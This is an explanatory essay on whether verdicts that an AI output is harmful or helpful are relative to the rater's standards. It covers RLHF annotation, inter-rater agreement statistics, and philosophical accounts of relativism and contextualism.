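# Are judgements that an AI output is harmful or helpful relative to the assessor's standards?

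## What does it mean to ask whether a rating is relative?

Companies that build chatbots have people label the chatbots' answers as harmful or harmless, helpful or unhelpful, or pick the better of two answers. Increasingly, other language models do this rating. Developers use the ratings to test a system and to train the next one.

Two readers often label the same answer differently. In many cases one of them has misread it or has a fact wrong, and the disagreement can be resolved without philosophy. But some readers seem to understand the answer equally well and know the same facts, yet disagree because they apply different standards. A standard covers which considerations count, how much each one weighs, and the threshold for calling an answer "harmful". The question is whether one of these readers must be mistaken, or whether a verdict of harm is true or false only relative to the standards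 of whoever assesses it, as relativists in philosophy hold about words like "tasty" and "knows".

### The fasting reply

A healthy adult asks a chatbot how to get through a five-day water fast. The chatbot's answer (the "fasting reply") gives a day-by-day plan, with medical warnings about who should not fast at all, which symptoms are reasons to stop, and why to see a doctor first. Ana and Ben are raters, people whom a developer pays or asks to label outputs. Raters are one kind of assessor, a term that covers anyone who judges an output or someone else's verdict on it. Ana rates the fasting reply harmful, but Ben does not.

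Ben can cite the pilot study *The impact of short-term intensive fasting on physical health and gut microbiota*, in which adults with obesity and adults of normal weight went seven days on water alone under medical supervision. Nobody had a serious adverse event. About a third felt fatigue, about a fifth had headaches, and somewhat fewer felt dizzy on standing, but all these symptoms passed without treatment. Ana can cite *Prolonged Water-Only Fasting Followed by a Whole-Plant-Food Diet*, a trial in people with high blood pressure and obesity. Six of the 26 participants took vegetable broth during the fast because of a symptom, and three of the six had come close to fainting. However, the people in Ana's study were unwell to begin with, and the chatbot's user does not have the medical supervision provided in Ben's.

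Now suppose that Ana and Ben have both read both studies and assign the same odds to everything that could go wrong. Ana thinks a plan that a stranger will follow alone at home is harmful if it carries even a small chance of a collapse. Ben thinks a competent adult who has read the warnings is free to take that chance, and that giving them this kind of information doesn't wrong them. They expect the same events but disagree about whether to call the reply harmful. Real disagreements are rarely free of factual disputes, but this example has to be, because otherwise one of them might simply be missing a fact.

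### From a label to a trained model

Developers use labels like Ana's and Ben's to train language models. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and developers then usually train it on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps.

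1. Raters judge or rank outputs by some criterion, such as whether they are harmful. Ana and Ben do their work here.
2. Where several raters have judged the same output, the developer combines their labels. If three of five raters side with Ben, majority rule leaves "not harmful". The developer could also keep the split and record that 40 per cent said "harmful".
3. The developer trains a reward model on the result. This is a second model, which gives any output a score for how well it meets the criterion, including outputs that no rater has ever seen.
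4. The developer adjusts the language model so that outputs with high scores become more likely.

In the last step, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They also usually repeat the steps and keep updating the labels, the reward model and the safety policies.

A rating or a choice used in this process is a reward label. If the labels on health questions come mostly from people like Ana, the trained model will tend to refuse the fasting request, and if they come mostly from people like Ben, it will tend to answer. The label is one word or one click and doesn't include the standard the assessor applied. A choice between two replies can contain even less information. Ana and Ben might both prefer the fasting reply to the same plan without its warnings, and their identical choices wouldn't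 show that they disagree about whether the reply is harmful.

Some developers have chosen not to tell raters which standard to use. In an influential 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote of "helpful" and "harmless" that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, quote the remark and object that the policy invites inconsistent labels and dilutes ethical standards. Whether it does depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne argues that raters may be standing in for the designers, giving evidence of some fact, or exercising an authority of their own, and that developers rarely make clear which.

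Other developers give raters a rubric, which is a set of written criteria that they have to apply. The rater can be a person or a machine. An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to grade the outputs of AI systems. Its grades can serve as test results or replace human labels in the first of the four steps. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that ranking outputs with a language model is ten times cheaper than paying people to do it.

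Ana and Ben's problem remains when language models do the rating with a shared rubric. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models rate the same chatbot answers using the same yes-or-no questions, including whether each answer was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it carried warnings. One set of answers dealt with automated decisions and with advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other five models by labelling most of that set unsafe. The explanation it generated, which is close to Ana's position, was that a language model should not be giving such advice at all.

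### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says "It's relative" about Ana and Ben could mean any of three things: that people in fact differ over what is harmful, that the truth of the verdict varies with the standards of the person who assesses it, or that nobody may impose a standard on anybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) draws the same distinctions for moral judgements in general, and calls the three positions descriptive, metaethical and normative. Only the second claim, about truth, is in question here, but people often assume that one of the other two settles it.

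The phrase is ambiguous in AI work too. In 2021, Askell and colleagues proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as the criteria for a well-behaved AI system and conceded that these criteria are "at least somewhat subjective". That could mean that raters will disagree, that the truth of a rating depends on the assessor's standards, or that whoever sets the policy should be modest. In context, the remark leads to the point that those who deploy a system are responsible for how they define the terms. Bai and colleagues' decision to let crowdworkers interpret the words is likewise a policy. A developer could adopt it while believing that every output has one correct rating and that crowdworkers left to their own judgement are the best way to find it.

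The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* illustrates the relativist claim about truth with two people who disagree about whether pretzels are tasty. On the relativist account, they are judging a single claim, which is true as assessed by the first person's taste and false as assessed by the second's. Likewise, "this reply is harmful", said of the fasting reply, would be true as assessed by Ana's standards and false as assessed by Ben's, with no further fact about which of them is right. This is one of several accounts of what a verdict says, and the others are also consistent with the story of Ana and Ben.

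This account differs from the platitude that harm depends on circumstances. The same fasting plan could be harmless for a healthy adult and dangerous for someone on insulin, and both judgements can be true for every assessor, without any appeal to relativism. The encyclopedia gives a parallel example: someone might judge polygamy right in one society and wrong in another because its consequences differ, and both judgements could still be true absolutely. Relativism becomes relevant only once the verdict specifies the reply, the user and the risks, so that only the assessors' standards can still vary.

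The claim about truth does not follow from the fact that people differ, mostly because people also differ over matters on which one side is plainly wrong. Two raters may disagree over whether a maths answer is correct, and no one concludes that arithmetic is relative to raters. Raters who share a standard can also reach different verdicts. The encyclopedia attributes to critics of relativism, including Philippa Foot, the argument that groups who share very general norms arrive at different particular norms when they face different circumstances or hold false beliefs. Two raters who both object to needless risk will label the fasting reply differently if one of them overestimates the danger.

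Relativists can reply that their view makes sense of differing judgements without having to say who is in error. That makes persistent disagreement some evidence for relativism, but not proof. Nor would agreement prove relativism false. If a developer hired only people who think like Ana, the labels would all match, but it would still be open whether "harmful" was true of the fasting reply for everyone or only by the standard the staff shared.

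Relativism about truth also does not imply that nobody may impose a standard. That claim is itself a judgement about what people ought to do, so if the truth of such judgements varies with standards, it is true by some standards and may be false by others. Ana's own standards might well require her to press for a model that refuses fasting requests, whatever Ben thinks. Neither relativism about truth nor the bare fact that Ben disagrees gives her a reason to stop. Conversely, someone who thinks Ben is simply wrong can still want chatbots to leave the decision to adults, on ordinary liberal grounds.

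The philosopher David Wong has tried to rebuild the connection between relativism and tolerance by adding a premise: we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, we will be unable to give such a justification in more cases, so we should tolerate more. The argument is reasonable, but its premise already favours tolerance, and it gives people no reason for tolerance if their own standards leave that premise out. Developers also cannot be tolerant by doing nothing, because the model will either answer the fasting request or decline it, and each choice favours somebody's standard.

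### Measuring how far raters differ

How much people differ is an empirical question, and researchers have ways to measure it. The obvious measure is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label, but this makes raters look more consistent than they are when one label is rare. If few answers are harmful, two raters who nearly always choose "not harmful" will agree nearly all the time, even if they barely read the text.

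The usual remedy is kappa, a coefficient that compares the agreement observed with the agreement to expect by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance. Chance can be defined in more than one way. In the most familiar version, Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each tossed a weighted coin that came up "harmful" exactly as often as that rater used the label (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*).

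Take two raters who each read the same 100 answers. Each calls 20 of them harmful, and they give the same label to 80.

| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First rater: not harmful | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two coins would both land on "harmful" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both on "not harmful" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. If each rater had instead called 50 answers harmful, and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. In the first case, the raters disagree on 20 answers, which is 62.5 per cent of the 32 on which the coins would be expected to disagree.

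Agreement also varies by label. When one rater said "harmful", the verdict that matters for safety, the other agreed 20 times out of 40, or half the time. When one said "not harmful", the other agreed 140 times out of 160, or 87.5 per cent of the time. The overall agreement of 80 per cent therefore comes mostly from outputs that both raters judged not harmful. These figures don't explain why the raters differ. A kappa of 0.375 could result from carelessness, a muddled question, or raters who differ in the way Ana and Ben do.

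Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement, and it works with any number of raters, ordered scales and missing ratings (*Rating Roulette*, 2025). *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the convention that an alpha above 0.80 supports strong claims and one above 0.667 supports tentative ones.

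Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change how strong agreement looks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated answers into other languages and checked whether each LLM judge kept the same verdict. On the safety of answers about regulated advice and automated decisions, the model Command-A gave matching labels 98.67 per cent of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Nearly all its labels were the same, so matches were almost guaranteed, and the few exceptions were hardly more consistent across languages than chance would produce. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), by contrast, an LLM judge and human raters applied a rubric of specific violations and agreed on only 86.7 per cent of labels, yet kappa was 0.71. Human raters agreed with each other on 88.9 per cent, with a kappa of 0.76. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 54 per cent, so both labels were in regular use and matches were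 far from guaranteed.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. One version measures absolute agreement and another measures consistency. If Ana scored every reply exactly two points more harmful than Ben did, the consistency version would be a perfect 1 and the absolute version would be lower.

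## What are the main accounts of what a verdict says?

Agreement statistics measure how often Ana and Ben give the same label. Whether one of them is wrong when they differ depends on what the label means, and philosophers have mostly worked out the possible answers using a simpler word, "tasty". In *Assessment Sensitivity*, John MacFarlane (2014) imagines someone who bites into an apple and says "Tasty". He finds that people tend to explain the remark in one of three ways. On the first, objectivism, it ascribes a property that the apple has no matter who is eating it. On the second, contextualism, it means that the apple pleases the speaker. On the third, expressivism, it describes nothing and only voices a liking, as smacking one's lips would. Contextualism has two versions, and MacFarlane's own view is relativism, so there are five accounts in all.

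### Objectivism

Objectivists about "harmful" hold that once the reply, the user and the risks are fully specified, the word is either true or false of the fasting reply, whatever standards Ana, Ben or anyone else holds. MacFarlane notes that objectivists can still let the threshold for a word vary with the setting, as it does for "tall", provided the ordering is the same for everyone. A children's app and a medical reference site could use different cut-offs for "harmful", as long as there was one correct answer about which of two replies is more harmful.

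The best reason to be an objectivist is that Ana and Ben seem to contradict each other. She says the reply is harmful and he says it isn't, so it seems that one of them must be wrong. Objectivists agree that one of them is wrong, and they need no special theory of meaning to explain the apparent contradiction. Philosophers who take this view of moral words, such as Russ Shafer-Landau, usually call it moral realism.

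MacFarlane objects that if tastiness were a property like redness, the way people judge it would be reckless. They call food tasty when they like it, even though they know that others don't. People who learn that everyone else sees green where they see red begin to doubt their eyes, but nobody doubts their own verdict on liquorice because a friend hates it. An objectivist could answer that people judge taste too poorly to notice their mistakes. In a 1999 study by the psychologists Kruger and Dunning, students in the bottom quarter on a grammar test placed themselves, on average, at about the 60th percentile, and seeing their classmates' answers did not lower their estimates. MacFarlane doubts that this answer rescues objectivism, because children learn "tasty" from eating things they enjoy, and it is hard to see how a word learned that way could stand for a property that most adults can't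 reliably detect. The objection is weaker for "harmful", because many raters would hesitate on hearing that a careful colleague disagreed.

### Two kinds of contextualism

Contextualists think that a verdict's truth depends on the standards in play where someone gives it, and doesn't vary with who assesses it. In the usual version, which is indexical, the verdict's content changes with the setting, as the content of "today" changes from day to day. MacFarlane compares this to "local". A bar can be local to Berkeley and not to San Diego, and people who call it "local" leave the place unsaid. On this account, Ana's label means that the fasting reply is harmful by Ana's standards, Ben's means that it isn't harmful by Ben's, and both are true. Stewart Cohen and Keith DeRose defend views of this kind about "knows", and James Dreier defends one about "good" and "wrong".

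Contextualism is attractive because it lets Ana be confident of her verdict after consulting only the facts and her own standards, without having to believe that her standards are better than Ben's. Ordinary speech also gives the view some support. The linguist Peter Lasersohn observed that people say a dish is "tasty for me", but nobody says a person is "five feet tall for me". A contextualist can treat plain "tasty" as short for "tasty for me".

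Nonindexical contextualists keep the verdict's content constant. *Nonindexical Contextualism* (MacFarlane 2007) introduces their position through an old dispute about tense. Suppose someone says "Socrates is sitting" at two o'clock and again at three, after Socrates has stood up. Eternalists think the speaker has made two claims, each with its own time built in. Temporalists think the speaker has made one claim twice, and that the claim was true at two and false at three. Both agree that the speaker was right at two and wrong at three.

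Nonindexical contextualists treat standards as temporalists treat times. Ana accepts the claim that the fasting reply is harmful, and Ben rejects the same claim. But whether each of them is right depends on their own standards, so again both are right. Nikola Kompa defended roughly this position about "knows" in 2002 and extended it to words such as "good" and "tall".

The view accounts well for how people report what others said. MacFarlane (2009), in *Relativism and Knowledge Attributions*, relays John Hawthorne's argument about such reports. Joe, who has a lot at stake, says that he doesn't know whether the bank will be open tomorrow. The next day Sarah, who has little at stake, reports that Joe said he didn't know whether the bank would be open today. She has to replace "tomorrow" but feels no need to replace "know", which suggests that "know" has the same content for both of them. Ben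 can likewise report that Ana called the reply harmful, without adding whose standards she used.

### Expressivism

A. J. Ayer thought that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and that "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. An expressivist about ratings would likewise say that Ana's label voices her disapproval of the fasting reply. Voicing disapproval is different from reporting it. A guest who says wearily, out of duty, that he liked the dinner reports a liking without expressing one, while a guest who smacks his lips expresses a liking without reporting it.

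Expressivism explains why it would be odd for a rater to label a reply harmful without disapproving of it. It also implies that neither Ana nor Ben is mistaken, since neither has described anything. They can still argue, because, as Charles Stevenson pointed out, people with opposed attitudes give each other reasons to change them, which he called disagreement in attitude.

Expressivism, the view that calling a reply harmful expresses disapproval of it, has trouble with sentences that use the word without disapproving of anything. Examples are the question "Is this reply harmful?" and the guideline "If the reply is harmful, the model should have declined." Peter Geach raised this problem in 1960. A rater who accepts the guideline and judges the reply harmful can validly conclude that the model should have declined, but only if "harmful" means the same in both premises. If its meaning is to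 express disapproval in the judgement and something else in the guideline, the argument is invalid. Later expressivists, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, have proposed solutions. MacFarlane raises the possibility that expressivists could adopt the relativist's semantics, which would narrow the gap between the two views.

### Relativism and the two truth rules

Relativists agree with nonindexical contextualists that Ana accepts and Ben rejects the same claim. But relativists hold that a verdict's accuracy depends on the standards of whoever is judging the verdict, who need not be the person who gave it.

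In a 2011 essay called *Relativism*, MacFarlane states the contrast by separating two situations. The context of use, c, is the one in which somebody gives a verdict. The context of assessment, c′, is the one in which somebody judges that verdict correct or incorrect. His example is taste, but the rules carry over to any kind of standard. Let w(c) be the facts in the context of use, s(c) the standard of the person who gives the verdict, and s(c′) the standard of the person who assesses it. For a sentence S, such as "The fasting reply is harmful", the rules are:

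- **Contextualist rule:** S is true as used at c and assessed from c′ if and only if S is true given w(c) and s(c).
- **Relativist rule:** S is true as used at c and assessed from c′ if and only if S is true given w(c) and s(c′).

Both rules take the facts from the context of use, so even on the relativist rule an assessor's opinions don't change what the reply contained or how likely a collapse was. The assessor supplies the standard on the relativist rule but makes no difference on the contextualist rule, because there c′ does not appear in the condition S must meet. A verdict is accurate, as assessed from c′, when the sentence is true as used at c and assessed from c′.

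Suppose Carla audits the labels. She has read the same studies as Ana and Ben and expects the same things to happen. She doesn't mind adults taking small risks, but she thinks nobody should fast for more than three days without a doctor, so by her standards the five-day plan is harmful.

| Label and rule | As assessed by Ana | As assessed by Ben | As assessed by Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's "harmful", contextualist rule | accurate | accurate | accurate |
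| Ben's "not harmful", contextualist rule | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Ana's "harmful", relativist rule | accurate | inaccurate | accurate |
| Ben's "not harmful", relativist rule | inaccurate | accurate | inaccurate |

Under the relativist rule, every assessor finds one label accurate and the other inaccurate, so nobody can consistently accept both. Carla is one more assessor, and her siding with Ana, for her own reasons, doesn't make Ana's label any truer as assessed by Ben. An objectivist would say that all three assessors should have the same entries, and that at least one of them is mistaken about which label is accurate.

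The two rules give the same result when people assess their own verdicts at the moment of giving them. Ana's label is accurate as assessed by Ana on either rule, so on both theories a rater should choose the label that fits the facts and her own standards. MacFarlane concedes that if this were the whole story, relative truth would be unnecessary, because any relativist theory could be replaced by a contextualist one that recommended exactly the same assertions. The theories differ only when people judge somebody else's verdict or reassess an old one of their own, and MacFarlane ties this difference above all to a rule about when a speaker must take an assertion back.

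The best reason to accept relativism is that it has two advantages that no other account combines. Ana can rely on her own standards, as contextualists allow, and Ben still denies what she asserts, as objectivists insist. Critics doubt that two people can contradict each other if neither has made a mistake.

### Lost disagreement and the shared scoreboard

Relativists object that contextualism makes disagreement disappear. If Ana means that the reply is harmful by her standards, and Ben means that it isn't harmful by his, their labels are compatible. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, compares them to one person saying "My name is John" and another saying "My name is not John". But Ben would naturally answer Ana with "No, that's wrong", which would be a bizarre response to a remark about her own standards.

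Nonindexical contextualism does not bring the disagreement back. Ben rejects the same claim that Ana accepts, but that isn't enough for them to disagree. If one temporalist says at two o'clock that Joe is sitting and another denies at three that he is sitting, they have accepted and rejected the same claim without disagreeing.

A contextualist could reply that the conflict is only apparent. But the case for contextualism rests on how people use words, so the more confusion contextualists attribute to speakers, the less they can rely on usage as evidence.

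DeRose has a better answer, adapted from David Lewis, who compared a conversation to a game with a scoreboard. The scoreboard is a running record that includes how strict the participants are currently being. If a sceptic and her opponent both use "know" by the standard on their shared scoreboard, she denies exactly what he affirms. Similarly, if Ana and Ben were talking to each other, "harmful" would mean harmful by the standard their conversation had established. Until they had established a standard, each could use the word to press for one. By saying "It's harmful", Ana would then be partly trying to make the conversation stricter.

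In 2006 MacFarlane thought this a decent account of why people keep arguing when they have no common standard. By 2014 he was less favourable to it. He argued that contextualists should expect people to stop once both can see that no common standard will emerge, since neither can then be saying anything true. But people often continue. A shared standard also weakens the original appeal of contextualism, because Ana could no longer be sure of her verdict without finding out what Ben would accept.

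MacFarlane's main rejoinder is that people disagree outside conversations too. At ten, he used to say that fish sticks were delicious. He now denies it and thinks he disagrees with his younger self, though the two can't have a conversation. An adult who overhears children laughing at knock-knock jokes may think they are wrong about what is funny, though the children don't know anyone is listening. Two research groups, unaware of each other, investigate the same epidemic using different evidence. One concludes that it probably came from birds, and the other that it probably didn't. When the groups meet, they accept that their conclusions conflict. He argues that it would be hopeless to stretch "conversation" to cover all these cases, because a shared scoreboard only makes sense for an exchange with limits.

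The three cases aren't equally relevant to Ana and Ben. The research groups can pool their evidence and perhaps settle the matter, but Ana and Ben have no more evidence to share. The overheard jokes are a closer parallel, but a contextualist can say with some plausibility that the adult is only expressing a different sense of humour. The rejoinder still shows that a scoreboard can't explain every case in which people think they disagree.

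### Can written guidelines be the scoreboard?

Raters often resemble the two research groups, since they may label the same outputs from different cities and never speak. If a scoreboard needs a conversation, these raters have no scoreboard, and when developers let crowdworkers interpret "harmful" as they see fit, nothing else gives them a shared standard. But a developer can issue written guidelines to raters who never meet. Suppose that under the guidelines any plan for fasting longer than two days counts as harmful. Every rater who follows them then uses "harmful" by the same standard, and if two raters label the five-day plan differently, at least one has misapplied the rule. Contextualists can therefore explain disagreement between strangers in the cases the rule covers.

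The explanation fails where the wording doesn't settle a case. A rule against "significant risk of physical harm" leaves raters to decide what is significant, and Ana and Ben will decide differently. In a conversation, they could notice this and negotiate a shared standard. Raters who never meet decide separately, so for the contextualist their labels are again compatible, because they were made under different standards. More detailed wording leaves less for raters to decide but may not settle every case. Even with the specific rubric in *EUDAIMONIA*, human raters sometimes disagreed, although some of those disagreements may have been mistakes. A developer could also rule on disputed cases and add the rulings to the document, much as people in a conversation update their standards as they talk.

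Guidelines also change what a label means. Ben might apply the two-day rule correctly and then remark, "By the guidelines it's harmful, but it isn't really harmful." The remark makes sense, so the guidelines don't fix what he means by "harmful" in every context. Like a referee's ruling, his label records that the reply falls under a rule, whether or not he likes the rule. Two companies with different rules can therefore label the same reply differently without contradicting each other. But they do contradict each other if one tells the public that the reply is harmful and the other says it is harmless, and they share no document that could settle the matter. So guidelines can settle which label is correct within one project, as long as their wording covers the case, but not whether the guidelines themselves draw the line in the right place.

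### "Knows" and "safe"

"Tasty" may be a poor model for words that involve evidence and risk. Relativism about "knows" offers a closer one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* explains MacFarlane's case for it, which starts from a puzzle. A man says that he knows he has two dollars in his pocket, because he got them as change at breakfast and has bought nothing since. Asked whether he knows that nobody has picked his pocket, he admits that he doesn't. The admission seems to cost him the knowledge he began with:

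1. If he has two dollars in his pocket, it obviously follows that no thief has taken them.
2. Anyone who knows something can come to know what obviously follows from it without investigating further.
3. He cannot know, without investigating further, that no thief has taken the money.
4. So he does not know that he has two dollars in his pocket.

He can check his pocket, but then someone will ask whether he can tell real notes from counterfeits.

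Philosophers who think that "knows" has one fixed standard must accept the sceptical conclusion, insist that the man knew all along that he hadn't been robbed, or give up the second step. Contextualists can avoid all three options. They hold that knowing something means being able to rule out the relevant alternatives, and that the question about pickpockets made theft relevant. On their view, the man was right to claim knowledge before the question and to disclaim it afterwards. But contextualists, too, have trouble explaining disagreement. If someone later tells the man that he didn't know, because he couldn't rule out counterfeits, he will defend his claim or withdraw it rather than reply that it was true by the standards of that morning.

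Hawthorne and Jason Stanley make the standard depend on what is at stake for the person who is said to know. This lets them explain the disagreement, but MacFarlane points out that it also commits them to the truth of some strange remarks. A customer who urgently needs cash could truly say that she doesn't know the bank's Saturday hours but would know them if the money mattered less to her. MacFarlane proposes instead that the assessor's standards determine which possibilities of error a person has to rule out. The claim about the two dollars can then be accurate as assessed by a friend and inaccurate as assessed by somebody worried about forgery, though neither can accept both the claim and its denial.

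"Safe" is like "know" in that both words need a standard for what is enough. A person knows something only if they have ruled out enough ways of being wrong, and a plan is safe only if there are few enough ways of getting hurt. Suppose the raters have only the user's word that he is healthy. Ben calls the fasting reply safe. Carla asks whether he can rule out that the user takes insulin and hasn't mentioned it. Ben can't, and like the man with the two dollars, he may now feel pressed to withdraw the word "safe", although he has learned nothing new about the user.

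MacFarlane adds that standards for knowledge may not form a single scale from low to high. One person may insist on ruling out thieves and another on ruling out forgeries. The same goes for safety. If Ana worries about a reader fainting alone, and another rater worries that a fast will trigger an eating disorder, neither is simply stricter.

"Safe" also differs from "knows" in that a regulator can define it for some purpose as a maximum chance of injury, and whether a product stays below that figure doesn't depend on who is assessing it. "Knows" has no comparable official limits. Without such a definition, though, "safe" behaves much as "knows" does. A company that calls its chatbot safe, then explains under criticism that it only meant "by our own standards", sounds evasive. Its critics thought it had made a claim that they could reject by their own standards. That counts against contextualism,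 but objectivists and relativists can both explain it.

### The accounts in ethics

The same dispute has a longer history in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Jussi Suikkanen, in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, distinguishes three ways of making moral truth depend on the standards of a person or a group. Old-fashioned subjectivists hold that someone who says "Eating meat is wrong" is reporting their own disapproval of it. This has the alarming consequence that boiling babies alive would not be wrong for a speaker who had no objection to it.

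Dreier's contextualism avoids the problem. In his view, a speaker's attitudes determine which property "wrong" stands for, but the speaker isn't talking about those attitudes. In Suikkanen's example, when Peter, a utilitarian, says that eating meat is wrong, he means that it fails to maximise happiness. When Julia, a virtue ethicist, says so, she means that a fully virtuous person wouldn't do it. Their actual attitudes pick out the property, so it stays the same when they imagine having other attitudes. If Ana's standards make "harmful" stand for exposing a lone reader to some chance of collapse, the fasting reply would still have had that property even if she had been more relaxed.

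Peter and Julia are still talking about different properties, so on this account, too, they don't disagree. Many contextualists reply, as Stevenson would, that the two have conflicting motives and that people mistake this practical conflict for a factual one. MacFarlane doubts that a clash of attitudes is enough to explain the disagreement, because people don't talk about such clashes the way they talk about disagreements. If Lizzie says "I like Sam", it would be strange to answer "You're wrong, I hate him."

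The newest approach, relativism, treats moral words as MacFarlane treats "tasty". "Eating meat is wrong" has the same content for everybody, but its truth depends on the assessor's moral standards. Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that truth can also depend on the assessor's information. In their example, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten miners live; if they block the wrong one, all ten die; if they block neither, one dies. Given what the rescuers know, they ought to block neither. An adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A can still say "No, you ought to block A", and seems to contradict them. Relativists can say that the adviser is rejecting the rescuers' own claim, and is right to do so given better information.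 Contextualists have replies, such as that the options should be ranked by their expected results, but they find it harder to explain why the adviser isn't changing the subject. Raters can be in the adviser's position. For example, a rater who knows that the user has a heart condition might reject a reply that was the best available given what the user had typed.

Suikkanen reports two doubts about extending relativism to ethics. First, it is hard to say what kind of property "wrong" could stand for if the same action can have it as assessed by one person and lack it as assessed by another. Second, people treat moral disagreement as a reason to re-examine their own views. If Ben's verdict is accurate by the only standards that count when he assesses it, it is unclear why Ana's opposition should make him doubt it.

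Moral realists have no trouble with that question, since on their view Ana may have noticed something that Ben has missed. They have more difficulty explaining disagreements that never end. The obvious realist explanation is that some people are better than others at moral inquiry, and, as Suikkanen notes, critics find this smug, because the better inquirers usually turn out to be "us". The charge is not quite fair, because a realist has to hold that at least one of Ana and Ben is mistaken but doesn't have to claim to know which. Foot's appeal to different circumstances or false beliefs won't help realists here, because Ana and Ben agree on the facts. Realists can only say that one of the two has given a competent adult's freedom too much or too little weight. Ralph Wedgwood, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, goes further. He argues that if people can know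 the basic moral principles by reasoning alone, then a moral disagreement involves an inexcusable failure of rationality, unlike a disagreement about what is tasty. Anyone who sees no such failure in either of two informed and careful raters will find that hard to accept.

### Does relativism refute itself?

The oldest objection to relativism about truth comes from Plato's *Theaetetus*. Protagoras taught that whatever a person believes is true for that person. Most people believe that Protagoras is wrong. By his own doctrine he must grant that their belief is true, and so that his doctrine is false. His defenders answer that he has to grant only that his doctrine is false for his opponents, and that it can remain true for him. A further problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if this is all he believes, it isn't clear why he tries to convince anyone.

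Whether or not that argument succeeds, it concerns relativism about all truth. A relativist about "harmful" claims only that the truth of verdicts of harm varies with the assessor's standards. That claim is about how a word works and is not a verdict of harm, so it can be true for everyone, including people who reject it. MacFarlane himself believes in an objective world that science can investigate. If "knows" is also relative, then whether MacFarlane knows that relativism is correct depends on the assessor's standards for knowledge, but whether it is correct does not.

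## Can two raters contradict each other without either being wrong?

Ana calls the fasting reply harmful and Ben denies it. They know the same facts, and many people would hesitate to say that either has made a mistake. Max Kölbel named such cases in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004). He defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He thinks most people accept that this can happen, at least over taste, but he then gives a short proof that it can't.

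### The argument step by step

Let p be the claim that the fasting reply is harmful.

1. Ana believes p, and Ben believes not-p.
2. It is true that p if and only if p.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
4. Suppose p. Then not-p is not true, so Ben has made a mistake.
5. Suppose not-p. Then p is not true, so Ana has made a mistake.
6. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

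The proof works for any subject, from the number of chairs in a room to the taste of sardines. Anyone who thinks Ana and Ben are both blameless has to reject one of the steps or explain what kind of blamelessness is compatible with the conclusion.

Objectivists accept the conclusion. But Kölbel objects that if they add only that we may never find out who is wrong, they leave a difference in people's behaviour unexplained. Two people who disagree about how many others are in the room assume that one of them has miscounted, and they check, whereas people who disagree about whether sardines taste good don't assume that one of them has made a mistake.

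Indexical contextualists reject the first step, because on their view there is no single p that Ana believes and Ben denies.

Expressivists can reject the second and third steps because they think verdicts can't be true or false. Kölbel argues that expressivism still doesn't allow for faultless disagreement. Ayer held that people can't really dispute questions of value, so on his view Ana and Ben don't disagree. Blackburn wants verdicts to have logical relations to one another, so on his view Ben's verdict does conflict with Ana's. But an expressivist like him would presumably accept that if a reply isn't harmful, it is a mistake to judge it harmful. The proof can be restated using that principle, which doesn't mention truth.

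The philosopher Crispin Wright has tried replacing classical logic with intuitionistic logic, which doesn't let us infer "one of them has made a mistake" from "it is not the case that neither has". Someone who adopts it can therefore decline to say that Ana or Ben is wrong. But Kölbel shows that the weaker statement is still provable, so this person must deny that both are blameless.

Kölbel himself changes the third step, proposing that it is a mistake to believe a claim that is not true from one's own perspective. Ana's verdict is true from her perspective and Ben's is true from his, so neither makes this mistake. Kölbel calls his view relativism, but by MacFarlane's classification it is nonindexical contextualism, because whether a belief is a mistake depends on the believer's standards rather than the assessor's.

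Kölbel thinks such words work this way because of how children learn them. Adults let a child call chocolate ice cream delicious even if they dislike it, but they correct a child who calls it delicious and has no inclination to eat any. Believing that something is delicious is tied to being inclined to eat it, and since people's inclinations differ, he thinks it would be "crazy" to require them all to agree.

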